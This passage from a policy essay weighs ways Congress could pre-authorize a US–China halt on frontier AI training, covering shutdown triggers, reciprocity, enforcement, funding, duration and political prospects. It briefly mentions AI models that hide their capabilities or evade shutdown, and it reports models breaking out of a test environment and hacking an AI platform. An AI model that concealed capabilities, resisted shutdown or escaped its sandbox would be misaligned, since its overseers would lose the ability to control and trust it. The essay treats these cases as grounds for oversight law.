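The finding in design C has to be specific enough for a court to uphold and broad enough to cover an accident nobody predicted. One possible template is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer of 2026. It would let the homeland security secretary decide when to shut down or slow a dangerous model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the possible triggers include a model that hides its capabilities or evades shutdown, conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a loss of control.

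Those triggers suit an order against one model better than a halt to a whole industry. A single cyberattack can easily cause $100 million in damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach might have counted as a loss of control, but few members of Congress would have wanted it to stop all frontier training. A halt law could set a higher threshold, or require evidence that other companies' models were likely to fail in the same way.

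Any trigger also affects how companies behave beforehand. A laboratory that knew an accident could stop its training would have more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to hide them. The law would therefore need to require companies to report incidents and protect employees who report incidents that their employers have not.

### Reciprocity, enforcement and money

A reciprocity clause should make the American cap depend on China complying with the agreement as well as signing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper on how such agreements should end, cites a figure that puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept training in secret while American laboratories stopped, it could erase that lead within a year. The law could require the president to certify every 90 days that China was complying, and suspend the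 American cap if he could not. A president who disliked the halt could end it by withholding certification, so Congress might also require the intelligence agencies to give Congress their own assessment of China's compliance.

Congress could copy many of a halt law's enforcement powers from the Sanders-Casar bill. The law would at least have to ban training runs above the cap, give inspectors a legal right to enter data centers, and set penalties. The Sanders-Casar penalties go up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Those penalties might deter a company that stood to gain billions of dollars by finishing a run, but they might also lead some members of Congress to vote against the bill. Fines large enough to cancel the profit could have much of the same deterrent effect.

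The Liccardo-Kiley bill would authorize $100 million for testing and verification standards, which a halt would also need, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. A halt law could itself appropriate a reserve that remains available until spent. Without that reserve, the halt could be activated during a budget dispute, when the inspection agency had no money to hire anyone. The law would also have to fund a small permanent staff, because inspectors cannot learn to check a data center in five days.

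### How long should the halt last?

Finke recommends that a halt last for a fixed period. Governments would create a new organization at the start, and when the period ended, that organization would set the conditions for safely resuming development. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Drafters would have little precedent to follow, because none of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty.

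Nobody can dispute whether a fixed period has ended. But Finke warns that companies that don't expect a renewal may spend the last months preparing to expand, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome will press governments when they decide whether to renew. An American law with a two-year halt would face both problems. Congress could reduce them by voting on an extension six months early and keeping the limits on large computing clusters until the last day.

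The new organization would also have to decide what counts as safe. It could ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough, but Finke notes that governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. American senators would surely want a say too. The law could let the United States accept a higher cap without a vote, because that would restrict companies less, but require a vote to extend the halt.

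Finke proposes requiring four months' notice for early withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. Four months' notice is fairly short by the standards of existing agreements; the 1972 missile freeze required six. An American law should keep the domestic cap in force until the notice period ends, so that a president could not free American companies from it overnight.

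### From day 0 to a binding commitment

The table estimates how long the United States would need before it could bind itself to a halt agreement if a serious AI accident happened on day 0 and the text with China was already finished. It assumes that the president wants a halt, China is ready the same day, and both governments sign on day 0, except under design C, where they have already signed and approved the text. It also assumes that the president ratifies on the day of the last vote, every member votes, and no court intervenes.

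| Route | Days | Basis for the estimate | Votes before day 0 | Votes after day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty | 50 to 258 | Signature to Senate vote for the 1963 test ban and for New START | None | 67 senators |
| Law passed afterwards | 13 to 122 | The 2008 bank rescue, from proposal to final vote; the 1972 missile freeze, from signature to final vote | None | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house |
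| Design A | 9 to 24 | Congress's approval of the Colombia trade agreement after its second submission; the assumed limit of ten session days | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house | A majority in each house |
| Design B | 35 | Five days to certify the agreement, as long as the first sanctions relief took after the 2026 Iran memorandum, then an assumed 30-day review | Same as design A | None, unless Congress tries to stop it |
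| Design C | 5 | The same five days, for a finding and notice to China | Same as design A, or 67 senators if the text is a treaty | None |

Design C would save 117 days compared with the missile freeze and about eight months compared with New START. The fastest construction of a data center took about 117 days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall by almost a third in 117 days.

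Pre-authorization would probably save less time if Congress acted as quickly as it has in past emergencies. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House rejected the plan nine days later, stock prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version thirteen days after the original request. In 2001 Congress authorized the use of force against the perpetrators of the September 11 attacks three days after they happened. If an AI accident frightened members as much as those events did, they might approve a finished halt text almost as fast as a president could activate one they had authorized in advance.

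Even if they were frightened, members of Congress might also disagree about how to respond. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, nearly all of them wanted to strike back at the attackers. After an AI accident, some would blame one careless company, and others would argue that the United States needed better AI to defend itself. The range of 13 to 122 days covers only laws that passed.

Design A would take only four to 19 days longer than design C. Most of the time saved comes from having a text and a draft bill ready, which both designs require. Unlike design C, design A still lets a majority in either house reject the halt, and lets the House cancel its own deadline, as it did with the Colombia agreement in 2008. Assuming a finished text also makes design A look faster than it may be, because a House majority could demand changes first, as House Democrats did in the 378 days before the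 US-Mexico-Canada bill reached Congress.

Design B takes the longest of the three to produce a binding commitment, because of the review. But the temporary cap could stop American training runs on the day of signature, so the halt might start as early as it does under design C.

A treaty's delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because companies might remain free to train until Congress passed an implementing law. Congress took another eighteen months to pass one for the Chemical Weapons Convention. All three designs cover enforcement in the law that approves the agreement or in an earlier one.

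### What early approval would gain

Beijing would know that the American side could carry out an agreement. Franklin Roosevelt made the same argument for advance authority over tariffs in 1934. Under design C, Congress would already have voted, and neither country would have to keep its laboratories idle while the other's legislature deliberated.

Authorizing a halt in advance would prove only that an American president could halt, so China would still have to consider that he might refuse to activate the agreement, or withdraw on four months' notice. An approval procedure also doesn't ensure that there will be an agreement to approve. A 1945 US law set out how to approve agreements to supply forces to the United Nations, but none was ever concluded. Early approval therefore helps most when negotiations are already going well.

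Early approval would also let Congress examine the halt before lawmakers were under pressure to act. The main clause of the 2001 authorization of force was about 60 words long, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later, sometimes against groups that did not exist when Congress voted. The Treasury's first bailout proposal in 2008 was three pages long and would have prevented courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. A halt law written in the week after an accident could be just as broad. Given a year, committees could ask chip makers, laboratories and the armed forces which clauses would not work.

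Some of the most valuable companies in the country would study the law closely because it could stop their main work. Their objections would give Congress much of the scrutiny it needed, even if members took less care over a halt that might never happen.

### Would it be a blank check?

The charge is fair against a loose version of design B, since members would be approving promises that nobody had written yet. The limits in the table address much of this concern. A president could choose a cap within a stated range but could not ban a field of research or agree to inspections that applied only to the United States. Design C leaves the president even less freedom, because every member can read the text before voting.

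But even a fixed text leaves the president in control of timing, and he could abuse that. If a company close to the White House had just finished the best model in the world, a halt would stop its competitors from catching up by training larger ones. The president could exaggerate an incident and activate the agreement to protect that company's lead. Congress would have to override his veto to cancel the activation.

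The best protection against misuse is to make the finding hard to fake. The law could require the president to publish the evidence, except for classified details, along with any dissent from the intelligence agencies. China would also have to activate its own halt on the same day, and it would have little interest in protecting an American company. If a president did halt AI on a false finding, the halt would last at most two years without a new vote. Two years is a long time to live with a bad decision, but a shorter term would give China less reason to stop.

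### Would the text go stale?

If the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite is right, a fixed cap would soon allow much more capable models. Design C therefore allows the cap to be lowered tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. At a threefold improvement each year, that reduction could offset about two years and one month of progress. This is why the authority would last two years, after which Congress would have to review the numbers.

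Changing a numerical limit can't correct every mistake, however. Finke points out that a limit on training computation does not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving models trained below it. Developers might also make models more capable by a method that the definition of training doesn't cover. A president could then activate the agreement and find that it no longer restricted what had caused the accident.

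Congress could combine designs A and C to reduce this risk. It would approve the current text and promise a vote within ten session days on any updated text the two governments agreed to. If a crisis came before an update passed, the president could still activate the old version. An outdated cap would work poorly, but it would stop the largest training runs while negotiators wrote a better one.

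### Could it pass before a crisis?

Congress has struggled to pass AI laws much milder than a halt law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into eleven bills to make it easier to pass. Some of these got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A halt law would involve foreign policy, defense, criminal law and spending, so it would probably go to at least as many committees as the original draft.

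The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders-Casar bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms, which the sponsors had said should make the bill a top priority. But Donald Trump will be president until January 2029 and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in the Senate, the same number of senators a treaty needs. The Democratic caucus will have 56 senators, by Stevenson's count, so even if united it would need eleven Republicans. Until 2029, pre-authorization is therefore no easier than a treaty unless Trump accepts it.

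Supporters can reply that a standby agreement is less drastic than an immediate ban, because nothing would stop until the trigger occurred and China stopped too. There is a little evidence that this difference matters. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the subject but did not endorse their ban, preferring "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, its chief executive had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" AI deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Neither the Alliance nor Khanna has endorsed a halt, but a bill that depended on Chinese participation and inspections would be closer to what they want.

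An unsuccessful bill could still be useful. If committees had held hearings on it and corrected the drafting, party leaders would have a bill to bring to the floor after an accident. Congress would still have to pass it then, but that might take closer to 13 days than to 122.

### What if the president will not activate it?

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence" and not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A president who held that view could sign a standby law as part of a larger deal and then never use it. Even if the law said the president "shall" act, it probably would not bind him in practice. Giving the decision to the homeland security secretary, as the Kill Switch Act does, would not help either, because the president can dismiss the secretary.

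Every other route has the same weakness, because a president who opposes a halt will not sign a treaty or send Congress an agreement either. Early approval therefore leaves its supporters no worse off, and it might put some pressure on him. After an accident, China would already have declared itself ready and the decision would be his alone, so he could no longer blame his inaction on slow negotiations or votes.

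Congress could also pass a domestic cap that took effect when a named official reported a trigger, whether or not the president activated the agreement. That would bind American companies without binding Chinese ones, which is what many opponents of a unilateral pause fear most. Federal officials would also still have to make the report and enforce the cap. The other possibility is to wait for a different president. A two-year authority passed in mid-2027 would last until mid-2029, giving Trump's successor about five months to use it.
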